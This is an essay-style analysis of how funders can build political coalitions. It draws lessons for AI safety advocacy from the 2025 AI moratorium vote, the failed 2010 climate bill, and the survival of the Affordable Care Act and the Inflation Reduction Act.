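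Now suppose the group already has enough staff, and the grant instead persuades it to endorse half of the bills it would otherwise have passed over. It then endorses 80 percent of popular bills and 65 percent of unpopular ones, so an endorsement multiplies the odds that a bill is popular by only 1.23. Legislators who know about the grant will discount the group's endorsements, including those of bills it would have backed without the grant.

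A funder therefore gains most by supporting groups that already agree with it but can't afford to act. These are only some of the groups whose names would look good on a letter.

### The moratorium vote of 2025

In AI policy, the closest thing to a test of whether diverse support moves legislators came in the summer of 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. Supporters in the technology industry said companies could not comply with fifty sets of rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the provision as a condition on federal broadband money.

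The opposition was as varied as any in Lorenz's data, and its members wanted different things:

| Who opposed the moratorium | What they wanted to protect |
|---|---|
| Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors | The states' power to pass and enforce their own laws |
| Parents' and child-safety groups | State rules on chatbots and other products that harm children |
| Unions, including the Teamsters | State limits on automated management and job loss |
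| Musicians and other performers | Laws against AI copies of a person's voice or likeness |
| Civil-rights and consumer groups | Rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing |
| Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon | A check on large technology companies |
| AI safety groups | State bills on the most powerful models, which had no federal counterpart |

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had long worked on children's safety online, and her state had passed a law protecting performers' voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years, with exceptions for both subjects. She abandoned the deal a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

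The opposition had persuaded fewer senators than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once his compromise had failed. With the Democrats united and 53 Republicans in the Senate, the opposition needed only four Republicans to strike it. The other Republicans had no reason to defend a provision that had already lost.

The signaling argument fits this contest fairly well. Republican senators would have expected unions and civil-rights groups to oppose a Republican budget bill and could learn little from their objections. Objections from 17 Republican governors were much more surprising and therefore more informative. Child-safety groups mattered to Blackburn in particular. But the governors were also defending their own authority, and senators may have given way to powerful people in their party without learning anything about voters.

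AI safety money supported some of the expert groups that argued against the moratorium. These groups may have helped by spotting the provision early, explaining it to others and passing information between offices that rarely talk to each other. Speed matters when a provision is inside a huge budget bill. But I think grants to allied constituencies had close to zero effect.

The governors, the attorneys general and the Teamsters had their own staff, access to senators and reasons to act. The Future of Life Institute had opened its program for unions, parents and religious groups only a few months earlier, and its New Orleans meeting was half a year away.

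The episode is better evidence that alliances work than that grants do. It also involved blocking a measure, which is easier than passing one. Seven kinds of opponents could vote down the same provision for different reasons, without having to accept one another's demands. A law on the most powerful AI models would need many of them to agree on a text.

In *The Flood*, Leicht calls this alliance "almost impossibly broad" and well suited to stopping things, but says its members agree on little of substance and are hard to redirect. He argues that most of them would never accept a deal that gave up state laws in return for narrow safety rules. Such a deal became a live issue when Congress took up a preemption bill in 2026. Child-safety groups and unions had fought the moratorium to save those state laws, so a safety group that offered to trade the laws away would lose the partners it had gained.

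## Climate funders and the failed cap-and-trade bill of 2010

In the late 2000s, foundations that wanted a federal climate law faced much the same choice that AI safety funders face now. They could pay for expert policy work and bargaining among elites in Washington, or for groups whose members around the country would press for a law. They mostly chose the first, an insider strategy. Their bill passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate in 2010.

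The bill relied on cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total greenhouse-gas emissions, lowers the limit over time and issues permits that add up to it. Companies that emit less than their permits allow can sell the spare permits to companies that emit more.

### The funders' plan

Congress had used cap-and-trade before, in a 1990 law that capped the power-plant pollution that causes acid rain. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that often works with business, helped write the law, and President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, pushed it through. The journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013) report in *The Too Polite Revolution* that the pollution fell by 64 percent, at a cost of less than $2 billion, compared with a forecast of $6.1 billion. Many climate campaigners concluded that a market-based plan with business support could win votes in both parties.

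In 2007 consultants working for six foundations published *Design to Win*, a strategy for climate philanthropy. They estimated that donors were giving $210 million a year to fight global warming and needed to give $525 million to $660 million, including $80 million to $100 million for carbon policy, especially in the United States. The next year the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to create ClimateWorks, a global climate foundation. Hewlett pledged $500 million of that, the largest grant in its history.

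The Environmental Defense Fund and four other large green groups joined some of the country's biggest polluters in the United States Climate Action Partnership. By the end of 2008 it had 32 members, including General Electric, Duke Energy, BP and Shell. Members paid up to $100,000 a year, committed their chief executives' time and made decisions by consensus. In January 2009 they published a blueprint that proposed cutting emissions by up to 80 percent by 2050 and giving polluters many free permits in the early years.

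The green groups expected the companies to bring Republicans and coal-state Democrats with them. The companies expected regulation and wanted to shape it. "You're either at the table or on the menu," Michael Parr of DuPont told Bartosiewicz and Miley. In April 2007 the Supreme Court had ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate greenhouse gases, and companies preferred a law they had helped write over agency rules that each new president might change. They also wanted the federal law to preempt the states' own climate programs.

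### Who received the money

Much of the $1.1 billion was for other countries and other subjects. ClimateWorks estimates that it spent about $15 million on American cap-and-trade in 2008. A group of climate foundations reported spending about $99 million on federal and state climate policy in 2009 and 2010 combined. Paul Tewes, who ran the Senate campaign, estimated that it alone cost $100 million or more, including the green groups' own spending.

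Bartosiewicz and Miley list many of the larger gifts. Most went to national green groups and to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that four former senators founded.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian Robertson, hedge-fund manager | Environmental Defense Fund | Over $40 million | 2005–2009 |
| Charitable trust of Robert Wilson, hedge-fund manager | Environmental Defense Fund | Nearly $24 million | 2008–2010 |
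| ClimateWorks | Bipartisan Policy Center | $8.2 million | 2009 |
| Hewlett Foundation | Bipartisan Policy Center | Over $6 million | 2009 |
| Sea Change Foundation | Natural Resources Defense Council | $2.9 million | 2009 |
| Sea Change Foundation | League of Conservation Voters Education Fund | $2.9 million | 2009 |
| Energy Foundation | BlueGreen Alliance Foundation | $300,000 | 2009 |

Only the BlueGreen Alliance Foundation, which brings unions and environmental groups together, had a labor constituency. Its $300,000 was general support.

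State and local groups received little. In 2008 more than a third of all foundation money for the environment went to five recipients, up from 13 percent a decade earlier. The partnership never invited the leading wind and solar companies to join, although they stood to gain from a carbon price.

In *Cultivating the Grassroots* (2012), the consultant Sarah Hansen argued for funding the groups that donors had passed over. She wrote the report for the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a watchdog that presses foundations to give more to poor communities. Hansen found that grantmakers gave $10 billion to environmental and climate work from 2000 to 2009, mainly for top-down strategies. Only 15 percent of environmental grant dollars went toward reaching poor and underserved communities, according to the committee's announcement, *Philanthropy Must Fund the Grassroots to Win on Environment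 and Climate*. She recommended at least 20 percent (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2012).

Hansen's figures show who received money but not what other recipients would have achieved with it. She also overlooks the acid rain law of 1990 when she claims that the movement had won no significant policy victory since the 1980s. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol objects that Hansen would reserve a share of funding for small groups almost regardless of whether their work bears on climate legislation.

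### From the House to the Senate

Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired the House energy committee, drafted the bill with Edward Markey of Massachusetts. To win over coal-state Democrats and industry, Waxman agreed to give away permits that President Obama had wanted companies to buy. In June 2009 the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against it.

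During the summer recess, activists from the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, confronted Democrats at town hall meetings over the climate bill and health reform. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and ran advertisements saying it could raise each family's energy bills by $3,100 a year. The green groups had set up their Senate campaign, Clean Energy Works, only after the House vote. It sent about 200 organizers to 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising with the slogan "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security."

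The bill's prospects in the Senate worsened in 2010. In January the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts, which left the Democrats with 59 votes, one short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. In April BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and senators could no longer easily offer oil states the concessions meant to win their votes. John McCain, who had sponsored earlier cap-and-trade bills, was fighting a primary challenge from the right. Lindsey Graham, another Republican whom supporters had counted on, withdrew. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill without a floor vote.

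### Skocpol's diagnosis

Skocpol compares this campaign with the one for the Affordable Care Act, which Congress passed in March 2010 under the same president and in the same weak economy. Health reformers compromised with business too, but they also had an organized constituency in Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organizations. The coalition raised $47 million, including $27 million from one foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, which began funding it in early 2008, a year before Obama took office.

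The coalition recruited existing organizations in dozens of states. Members of its steering committee had to assign two staff members to the campaign and contribute at least half a million dollars in money or other resources. They agreed on specific demands, above all a "public option", a government insurance plan people could choose instead of a private one. When the Senate wouldn't accept the public option, the coalition dropped it and kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest.

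The climate campaign had paid organizers, but Skocpol argues that it had no comparable network. The Climate Action Partnership negotiated the policy, while separate advertising campaigns asked the public to support climate action in general. Citizens had no part in shaping the bill, and the advertisements did not explain what it would do for them. In a May 2009 poll, just before the House vote, 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

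She also thinks the partnership was lopsided. Companies could help write the bill while belonging to trade associations that lobbied against it, as many did. The green groups had no other option, so they kept making concessions to hold the deal together. Groups to their left, such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, rejected those concessions, and by the spring of 2010 the movement could not unite behind any bill.

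For the next attempt, Skocpol suggests "cap and dividend", in which the government would sell all the permits and return most of the revenue to citizens in equal payments. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, had proposed a bill like this that would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year. Skocpol hopes unions, churches and associations of older people would organize for such a payment. She does not claim the bill could have passed in 2010, since it came late and had no movement behind it.

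Bartosiewicz and Miley interviewed more than 75 people and reached a related conclusion, though they give more weight to events and tactical errors. In their account, the green groups underestimated the backlash to the House vote, started the Senate campaign too late and wrongly expected Obama to lead it. They also found that a few West Coast foundations funded one another and shared advisers. Betsy Taylor, who had chaired the board of a grassroots climate coalition, told them this produced "groupthink".

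The two accounts are not fully independent. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *The Politics of America's Fight against Global Warming*, the Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned both. Lee Wasserman of the fund already held a similar view. At a symposium on the reports, he complained that the movement's messages had "too little heart and gut", according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013). Luers (2013) also links the defeat to what philanthropists chose to fund, but cites the same two reports for the claim that advocates failed to engage the public.

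### Other explanations for the defeat

Many campaigners blamed the recession. Unemployment was 7.2 percent when Obama took office, and some companies in the partnership began to lose interest in a costly new system. Skocpol answers that the same recession did not stop health reform, which shows that large reforms were still possible. But health reform gave people insurance, while a carbon cap would have raised their energy bills, so the recession probably did more damage to the climate bill than to health reform.

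The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) raises a different objection to both reports, arguing that the campaign's fatal flaw was hiding the price a cap would put on carbon. The two criticisms are compatible, because campaigners who avoided talking about the price left opponents free to supply their own figure and had little to say about what families would get in return.

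Supporters of the bill also complained that Obama put health care first. Skocpol points out that the climate bill moved faster than health reform for much of 2009, and that health reformers also complained that Obama was passive. When climate lobbyists asked for more help, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them to "get me some Republicans". Skocpol's answer is convincing for the House but less so for the Senate. Health reform occupied the Senate until Christmas Eve 2009, and Brown's win the following month cost Democrats their sixtieth vote before the Senate could turn to climate.

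The filibuster and party polarization are the rival explanations that are hardest to dismiss. Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame for the Death of the Climate Bill?* (2010) blamed structural obstacles, starting with the 60-vote rule, and said that the Cantwell-Collins bill had only divided supporters. Skocpol concedes that, in one respect, the 60-vote rule and regional divisions among Democrats are enough to explain the defeat.

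She thinks polarization made an insider strategy unworkable. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress on their environmental votes, and the gap between the parties' scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Republicans who compromised risked losing their primaries, so an alliance with chief executives could not win their votes. But polarization is also a problem for her remedy, because Republicans who feared Tea Party voters had little reason to respond to a network of unions and consumer groups.

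The health campaign's success is also less comparable than it looks, because the Senate had passed its health bill with 60 votes before Brown arrived. After that, Democrats needed only simple majorities, since they could make the final changes through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster. The health coalition's most important push came at this stage. The climate bill had never passed the Senate, so a similar push would still have had to win 60 votes. Skocpol also gives the health coalition more credit than the Senate insiders she interviewed, who dismissed its efforts.

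Money is another possible explanation. In a 2011 report called *Climate Shift*, the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet counted 1,246 climate and energy grants from nine foundations linked to *Design to Win*, totaling $368 million between 2008 and 2010. Because some records were missing, he estimated the true total at more than $560 million. He concluded that supporters of the bill had roughly matched or even outspent their opponents. Bartosiewicz and Miley point out that much of the evidence for that comparison came from tax filings that don't show what organizations spent on each issue.

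But in the two years before Obama's inauguration, electric utilities and oil and gas companies spent nearly $492 million on lobbying of all kinds, while the green groups spent about $35 million. The most plausible judgment is Skocpol's, that the campaign had far less money than its opponents but probably more than any earlier campaign for an environmental law, so its spending choices mattered.

Nisbet recommended giving more to a network of businesses and universities that worked on clean technology, and Hansen wanted more for community groups. Neither explained how the new recipients would have won 60 votes in the Senate.

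### What other grants could have changed

The House vote gives a rough idea of how far short the bill was in the Senate. About 17 percent of House Democrats voted against it. If senators had split the same way, 10 of the 59 in the Democratic caucus would have opposed it, leaving 49 votes. Skocpol reports that Republican senators unanimously refused to support any version. A network that won back half of the ten Democrats would have raised the total to 54, and winning back all ten would have raised it to 59, one short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

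Different grants would probably not have gotten the bill passed in 2010. The best chance came in late 2009, when Democrats held 60 Senate seats, and even then supporters would have needed the vote of every Democrat or of a few Republicans. Coal and oil states have as many senators as larger states, so the share of Democrats opposed was probably higher in the Senate than in the House.

Better grants could still have improved the odds without costing more. The health coalition's $47 million was less than half of what Tewes said supporters spent on the Senate climate campaign. If foundations had put $47 million into state networks in 2007 or early 2008, organizers would have been in place for the town hall meetings of August 2009. House members who had cast a difficult vote would have had allies at home, and left-wing groups might have had a demand they could share with the partnership. A bill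 would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate, but these grants might have led to a weaker bill that could pass or a stronger position for the next attempt.

In 2010, opponents of California's climate law put Proposition 23 on the ballot to block it. Community groups that had received some support helped turn out the voters who defeated the measure, according to a campaigner in KRCB's *Biggest Green Groups Get the Most "Greenbacks"*. But defending an existing law before sympathetic voters is easier than winning the Senate, and her account of her own side's success doesn't establish how many votes the groups added.

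Climate funders nevertheless concluded that they needed more allies, and many turned to labor before Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022.

### How far the lesson applies to AI

AI safety money is even more concentrated than climate money was. In 2008, five foundations supplied nearly half of all foundation giving for the environment. Coefficient Giving supplied about 90% of the AI safety money counted for 2025 in the previous estimate. If Coefficient Giving misjudges the politics, few other donors are large enough to pay for a different approach.

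AI ranks low among American voters' concerns, much as climate change did in 2008, when the Environmental Defense Fund's own research found that people cared more about jobs, gas prices and their families. Advertising can raise general concern without giving legislators an organized group to answer to. The Future of Life Institute budgeted more for advertising than for its work with outside groups, so its priorities look somewhat like the climate funders'. Unlike them, it began recruiting those groups before a major bill was on the floor.

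The closest parallel is federal preemption of state laws, which many AI companies want, as companies did in the climate negotiations. The Environmental Defense Fund conceded free permits so early that Waxman was surprised to hear an industry argument from an environmentalist. An AI safety group that offers preemption at the start would likewise be giving up its best bargaining chip.

The biggest difference between climate policy in 2010 and AI policy now is where the parties stand. Republicans were nearly united against a carbon cap, while Republican governors helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. An insider strategy could therefore work better than it did in 2010. So could a broad coalition, because faith and parents' groups have influence with Republicans that the health coalition lacked. But Republicans may not stay open to AI regulation. Skocpol dates the sharp rise in Republican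 doubt about global warming to 2007, when conservative media began to treat it as a hoax. Climate campaigners kept planning as if the party had not changed.

AI safety laws would also burden ordinary people less than the climate bill would have. A cap on emissions would have raised energy prices across the economy and threatened jobs in coal regions. Requiring a few AI developers to test their models and report incidents would barely affect household budgets, so supporters don't need to offer households a dividend in compensation. Stricter measures, such as a halt to training more powerful models, could threaten investment and jobs and would meet more of the opposition that the climate bill met.

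The health coalition's unions and community groups already wanted health reform, and a grant helped them work together on it. Most unions and parents' groups have no settled position on catastrophic AI risk, so an AI safety funder would have to start well before a bill reaches the floor, beginning with the procedural demands these groups already share.

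## Whether broad coalitions make laws last

Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 and the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate and health-care law, in 2022. Unions and community groups campaigned for both laws, and no Republican voted for the final version of either. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, when they next controlled both Congress and the White House. After regaining control of both in 2025, they cut deeply into the Inflation Reduction Act.

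### How supporters can protect a law

Suppose a law pays hospitals to treat patients who used to be uninsured, and a later Congress considers repealing it. Hospital managers see the threat to their budgets, and patients' groups warn their members that they could lose coverage. Senators then expect to lose some of these people's votes if they support repeal. This defense fails if patients don't know where their coverage comes from, hear about the threat too late, or would vote for the same party anyway. A coalition can explain the benefit, watch for changes and organize a response, but it has much less influence over party loyalty.

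The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, traced what happened to major reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing after Congress passed them. Most eroded. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, points out that Congress often weakened them without repealing anything. Patashnik calls it smothering when a reform remains law but later policies defeat its purpose.

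Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of agencies, committees and interest groups and change the politics. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set fares and routes. An airline that wanted protection from competitors no longer had an agency to ask. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but left in place the committees that had written them, and Congress soon began adding new loopholes.

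If he is right, a coalition that wins a law and then goes home has done only part of the job.

### Health Care for America Now

Health Care for America Now, the coalition that Skocpol contrasted with the climate campaign, raised a little over $47 million. In *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act*, the historian Benjamin Soskis traced $26.5 million of it to Atlantic Philanthropies, $4 million to the California Endowment and $1 million each to two smaller foundations. Individuals gave $6 million, most of it from George Soros. The coalition's member organizations, which had their own members to answer to, contributed about $9 million, roughly a fifth of the total.

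According to Cramer and Novick's *Executive Summary of Findings and Lessons from the HCAN Campaign*, an evaluation that Atlantic commissioned, the coalition's eight founders were the AFL-CIO, the service employees' and public employees' unions, and five progressive advocacy groups, including MoveOn. The largest teachers' union, the National Women's Law Center and the NAACP joined later.

The coalition worked in 43 states. It spent more than $17 million on field organizing and gave 90 percent of that to state groups that already had staff and knew the local politicians. The national office supplied strategy, advertisements and printed materials. The state groups signed contracts promising a set number of calls to Congress, meetings with politicians and press events.

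Atlantic paid early and up front, without making later installments depend on results. It was based in Bermuda, so American limits on lobbying by foundations did not apply to it, and an American foundation could not simply copy the grant.

Soskis interviewed 36 people about the campaign and concluded that the coalition had helped, though he could not say how much. The most detailed claims come from Marc Stier, who ran its Pennsylvania branch. He counted 44 public events that the state's Democratic members of Congress held in the weeks after the first Tea Party protests of August 2009, and says his side outnumbered the protesters at about 40 of them. Four of the six moderate Pennsylvania Democrats his group worked on voted for the final bill. The coalition's director also counted Betsy Markey of Colorado as a success, but her spokesman told Soskis that the group had played very little role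 in her decision.

Stier had reason to overstate his group's influence, and Markey's office had reason to understate it, because politicians like to appear independent. The requests that congressional offices made at the time are better evidence. Several offices asked the coalition for more phone calls and bigger crowds, which they probably would not have done if they thought its help was worthless.

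The coalition did much less to protect the law after it passed. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Health Care for America Now! Campaign* lists a six-month launch grant of $10 million in 2008. The foundation's *Protecting Health Care Reform Implementation* lists a six-month grant of $500,000 to defend the law after passage.

Atlantic had hoped to leave a network that could run later campaigns, but the contracts may have worked against this. Stier says groups that had to meet targets for events and press coverage learned to focus on those targets instead of building lasting relationships. Three Pennsylvania Democrats whose votes he credits partly to the coalition, Chris Carney, Kathy Dahlkemper and Paul Kanjorski, lost their seats in November 2010. In January 2014 the Washington Post reported that the coalition was "declaring victory and going home". According to InfluenceWatch, a site critical of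 such groups, the coalition's name later passed to a project of the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a progressive nonprofit.

### The failed repeal of 2017

The organization Atlantic had paid for was gone by the time Republicans tried to repeal the law, so it could have affected the outcome only through the members and contacts it left behind. Unions and MoveOn campaigned against repeal, but so did hospitals, doctors' associations and AARP, the large association of older Americans, with their own money and for their own reasons.

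The House passed a bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act in May 2017. In the last week of July, the Senate rejected three versions. The closest vote was 51 to 49, with three Republicans joining the Democrats in opposition.

Keeney (2025), in *Obamacare's popularity is the Republicans' problem*, attributes the failure to repeal the Affordable Care Act mainly to the coverage that millions of people stood to lose. In *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu surveyed the same people repeatedly and found that support for the law rose when Republicans were in a position to repeal it. They had expected this because people care more about losing something they have than about gaining something new. KFF Health News' *Repeal & Replace Watch* pointed out that Republicans also had fewer health-policy experts than Democrats and were attacking some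 provisions that their own voters liked.

The law's individual mandate required people to buy insurance or pay a penalty. It was meant to hold down premiums by keeping healthy people in the insurance market, but people noticed the penalty far more than any effect on their premiums. In December 2017 Congress cut the penalty to zero as part of a tax bill. *Healthcare Reform Repeal Efforts in the United States in 2017* (Hoornbeek, Lanese and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this change with the failure of full repeal. The same groups had defended the whole law all year, so the breadth of their coalition can't explain why the coverage survived and the penalty did not.

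### The climate law's partners

After 2010, climate funders gave more to labor and to the environmental-justice movement, which fights the concentration of pollution in poor communities and communities of color. Their main labor partner was the BlueGreen Alliance, which the Sierra Club and the United Steelworkers founded in 2006.

In February 2009 Terry O'Sullivan, president of the Laborers' International Union, told a green-jobs conference that workers should stop letting corporations make them choose between jobs and the earth. His union, which represents construction workers, had joined the alliance a few months earlier, according to Laskow's *Labor Pains, Evergreen*. By January 2012 the climate bill had failed and the 2009 recovery act money had run out.

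The Laborers' union left the alliance over Keystone XL, a planned pipeline to carry oil from Canada's oil sands to the United States, which the union expected to build. Common Dreams' *Dirty vs. Green Jobs* (2012) reports that six unions joined the Sierra Club and other environmental groups in backing President Obama's decision to refuse the pipeline a permit.

LIUNA (2012) said in its departure statement that construction workers faced 16 percent unemployment, and it called the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council "job killers". It also said it had supported tighter limits on carbon emissions than the Obama administration had. The union had agreed with its partners about climate policy but left over one project its members wanted to build.

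The alliance survived the loss, but the wider labor movement was divided too. A year later, the Laborers, the Teamsters and the electrical workers' union were still pressing the AFL-CIO's president to endorse the pipeline outright, and he was still refusing, according to LAWCHA's *The AFL-CIO and Keystone XL Pipeline* (2013).

Environmental-justice groups later received large sums. In November 2020 the Bezos Earth Fund announced $791 million in climate grants. Three funds that pass money on to community groups received $43 million each, together 16 percent of the total, while five big environmental organizations received $100 million each.

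The Inflation Reduction Act included much of what these partners wanted. Its tax credits for clean energy were typically five times larger if a company paid prevailing wages and trained apprentices. A fuel producer that met both conditions, for example, could claim $1 a gallon instead of 20 cents. Projects in low-income areas and in communities that had depended on fossil fuels earned larger credits. The law also created grants for environmental-justice work and a $27 billion fund for clean technology, aimed especially at disadvantaged communities.

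### What Congress cut and kept in 2025

President Trump signed the budget law, commonly known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on 4 July 2025. The table shows what it did to the climate law's main tax credits. The estimates are by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation and appear in the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). They cover slightly different years, so adding them together gives only an approximate total.

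| Tax credit | Change in 2025 | Effect on the federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles (new, used and commercial) | Ended for vehicles acquired after September 2025 | Saves $189.7 billion |
| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended after December 2025 | Saves $98.6 billion |
| New zero-emission power plants | Wind and solar must start construction by 4 July 2026 or produce power before 2028; nuclear, geothermal and storage keep full credit into the 2030s | Saves $152.2 billion |
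| Factories making clean-energy parts | Ends early for wind parts and critical minerals | Saves $48.8 billion |
| Hydrogen | Construction must start before 2028 instead of 2033 | Saves $5.9 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | New limits on foreign ties only | No change |
| Carbon capture | Larger credit for carbon that companies reuse | Costs $10.9 billion |
| Clean fuels | Extended two years, to 2029, with a lower rate for aviation fuel | Costs $25.7 billion, including a small biodiesel credit |

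Consumers therefore lost nearly all their credits. For power plants and factories, the projected savings are about half what the committee estimated in 2023 for full repeal. The Congressional Research Service warns that the committee's methods and data changed between the two estimates, so half is only a rough guide. Wind and solar plants that started construction before 2025 kept their older credits, which will cost the government money for years.

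Congress mostly took back grant money that agencies had not yet legally committed. BlueGreen Alliance's *What Survived?* (2025) lists $516 million taken back from the environmental-justice grants, $2.4 billion from a program to repair neighborhoods that highways had cut apart, and $1.8 billion from funding for low-carbon road materials. Congress also repealed the $27 billion clean-technology fund, but the Environmental Protection Agency had already committed nearly all of it, leaving only about $19 million to take back. As of August 2025, the administration was still trying to recover the rest in court and had frozen the environmental-justice grants. A charge on methane leaks from oil and gas operations won't begin until 2034, much later than originally planned.

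The wage and apprenticeship bonuses survived, along with the bonuses for using American-made parts and for building in low-income or fossil-fuel communities. Cities, tribes and nonprofits can still collect credits as cash payments. But once wind farms can't claim a credit, they can't collect the bonuses added to it either. Patashnik's term "smothering" fits these provisions, although Congress did it by shrinking the credits they depend on.

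### Separating the coalition from the benefits

The health law's survival and the climate law's losses don't show that one had a better coalition. In 2017, three of 52 Republican senators voted against the narrowest repeal bill, and it failed. In 2025, three of 53 opposed the budget law, and it passed 51–50 on Vice President Vance's vote (Moczulewski, Abouhosah and colleagues, 2025, *One Big Beautiful Bill passed in the Senate*). One more Republican seat in 2017 would probably have produced a tie for Vice President Pence to break. Republicans also couldn't reject the climate cuts in 2025 without voting against extending their party's tax cuts, while the 2017 bills dealt almost entirely with health care.

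The 2025 budget bill also required many adults who had gained Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act to show that they were working. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to leave about 10 million more people uninsured by 2034.

In 2023 about 488,000 people claimed the climate law's credit for a new electric car, worth $6,709 on average, according to the second part of the Congressional Research Service analysis. Repeal took nothing from them because they already had the car and the money. It hurt people who hadn't bought a car yet, and few of them knew they were losing anything. People need health insurance every year, so its current users have a benefit to defend.

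The companies that did best had an ongoing interest and had influence with Republicans. Nuclear plant owners, carbon-capture companies and farm-state fuel producers kept their credits or gained larger ones. Factory investment also gave some Republicans a reason to protect the law, and 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits in March 2025. But only two House Republicans voted against the final bill in July, so at least 19 of the 21 voted for it. Most of them put party loyalty and the rest of the package ahead of jobs at home.

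The climate law's coalition was broad in that it included unions, environmentalists and community groups, but nearly all of them had closer ties to Democrats than to Republicans. The alliance that got the moratorium on state AI laws removed from the same bill included Republican governors. This suggests that a coalition protects a law better if some members have influence with the party most likely to attack it.

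Health Care for America Now probably helped the health law last mainly by helping it pass. Once people had coverage, hospitals, patients and state governments had their own reasons to defend it. Union and environmental-justice support for the climate law may have had a similar effect by adding benefits that more people would want to keep. But most of those benefits had less than three years to reach anyone, and many were still at the grant-application stage when the government changed.

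### What a frontier-AI law would lack

Suppose Congress requires the developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. If the law prevents an engineered pandemic, hundreds of millions of people will benefit without being able to know it. Galvin and Thurston, who study how policies create their own supporters, note that constituencies struggle to form when people can't see a benefit or trace it to the government.

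The companies, though, would know exactly what the tests cost them. An AI safety law would be much like the health law's individual mandate, which imposed a cost people could see in return for a benefit they couldn't. The loss aversion that helped save people's insurance would instead favor the companies, because they would feel the loss. The developers' super PACs could also keep pressing Congress for years after the safety groups' donors had moved on.

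Opponents might be able to weaken the law without a repeal vote. Congress could halve the budget of the office that reviews the tests, or an administration could approve every company's plan without reading it. After the 2017 repeal failed, Patashnik warned that voters find such administrative changes harder to notice, so politicians can weaken a law without losing votes over it. A broad coalition would help only if someone in it had the job of reading budgets and agency notices, and a union or parents' group is unlikely to do that for a subject outside its main work.

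Legislators could give some people a continuing stake in the law:

- State attorneys general could enforce it, and would resist losing that power as the governors did in 2025.
- Employees who report dangers could gain legal protection that they would not want to give up.
- Independent auditors would depend on it for their business, although they might care more about their fees than about the quality of the tests.
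- Companies that had already paid for testing might prefer that new rivals pay for it too.

Publishing incident reports would make some dangers visible as well, though people would see near misses more often than the disasters the law prevented.

Allied groups could add provisions to a law that visibly benefit their members. A parents' group would defend a rule against chatbots that encourage self-harm, and a union would defend a right to bargain over workplace software. But Congress can cut one part of a law and leave another, as it did to the climate law. If the child-safety rules and the pathogen tests are separate programs, parents can save theirs while the pathogen tests disappear. Parents' support would protect both if one office ran all the tests, with a single budget and the same power to demand information from companies, because parents would then have a reason to fight a cut aimed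 at the pathogen work. But the office might spend most of its time on the harms its loudest defenders cared about.

When a funder makes a grant also matters. Suppose a bill has a 20 percent chance of passing and, if it passes, a 50 percent chance of surviving the next change of government, so its chance of becoming a lasting law is 10 percent. A grant that adds five percentage points to the chance of passage raises that to 12.5 percent. A grant that adds five points to the chance of survival raises it only to 11 percent if the funder pays before the vote, because the bill will probably fail and the money will be wasted. If the funder waits until the bill has passed, the same grant raises the law's chance of lasting from 50 to 55 percent.

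That is an argument for keeping some money back. Atlantic's much smaller grant after 2010 suggests it did not do so on the same scale. But partners that lose their AI staff right after the vote can't be rebuilt quickly, and the decisions about who will enforce the law and who will have something to lose come before it passes.

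## What holds a coalition together, shared beliefs or shared resources

A coalition that has to defend a law for ten years needs members who stay after the vote, and after the grant that paid for their AI work runs out. Political scientists disagree about whether groups stay together because they want the same things from government or because each has something the other needs, such as money, votes or access to officials. If shared beliefs matter most, a grant can help like-minded groups do more but can't make allies of groups that want different things. If resources matter most, a rich funder could assemble a coalition from almost any groups, but they would have little reason to stay once the payments stopped.

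### The Advocacy Coalition Framework

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the Advocacy Coalition Framework in 1988 to explain how policy changes over a decade or more. It has become a standard tool in political science. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogues 161 applications of it from 2007 to 2014.

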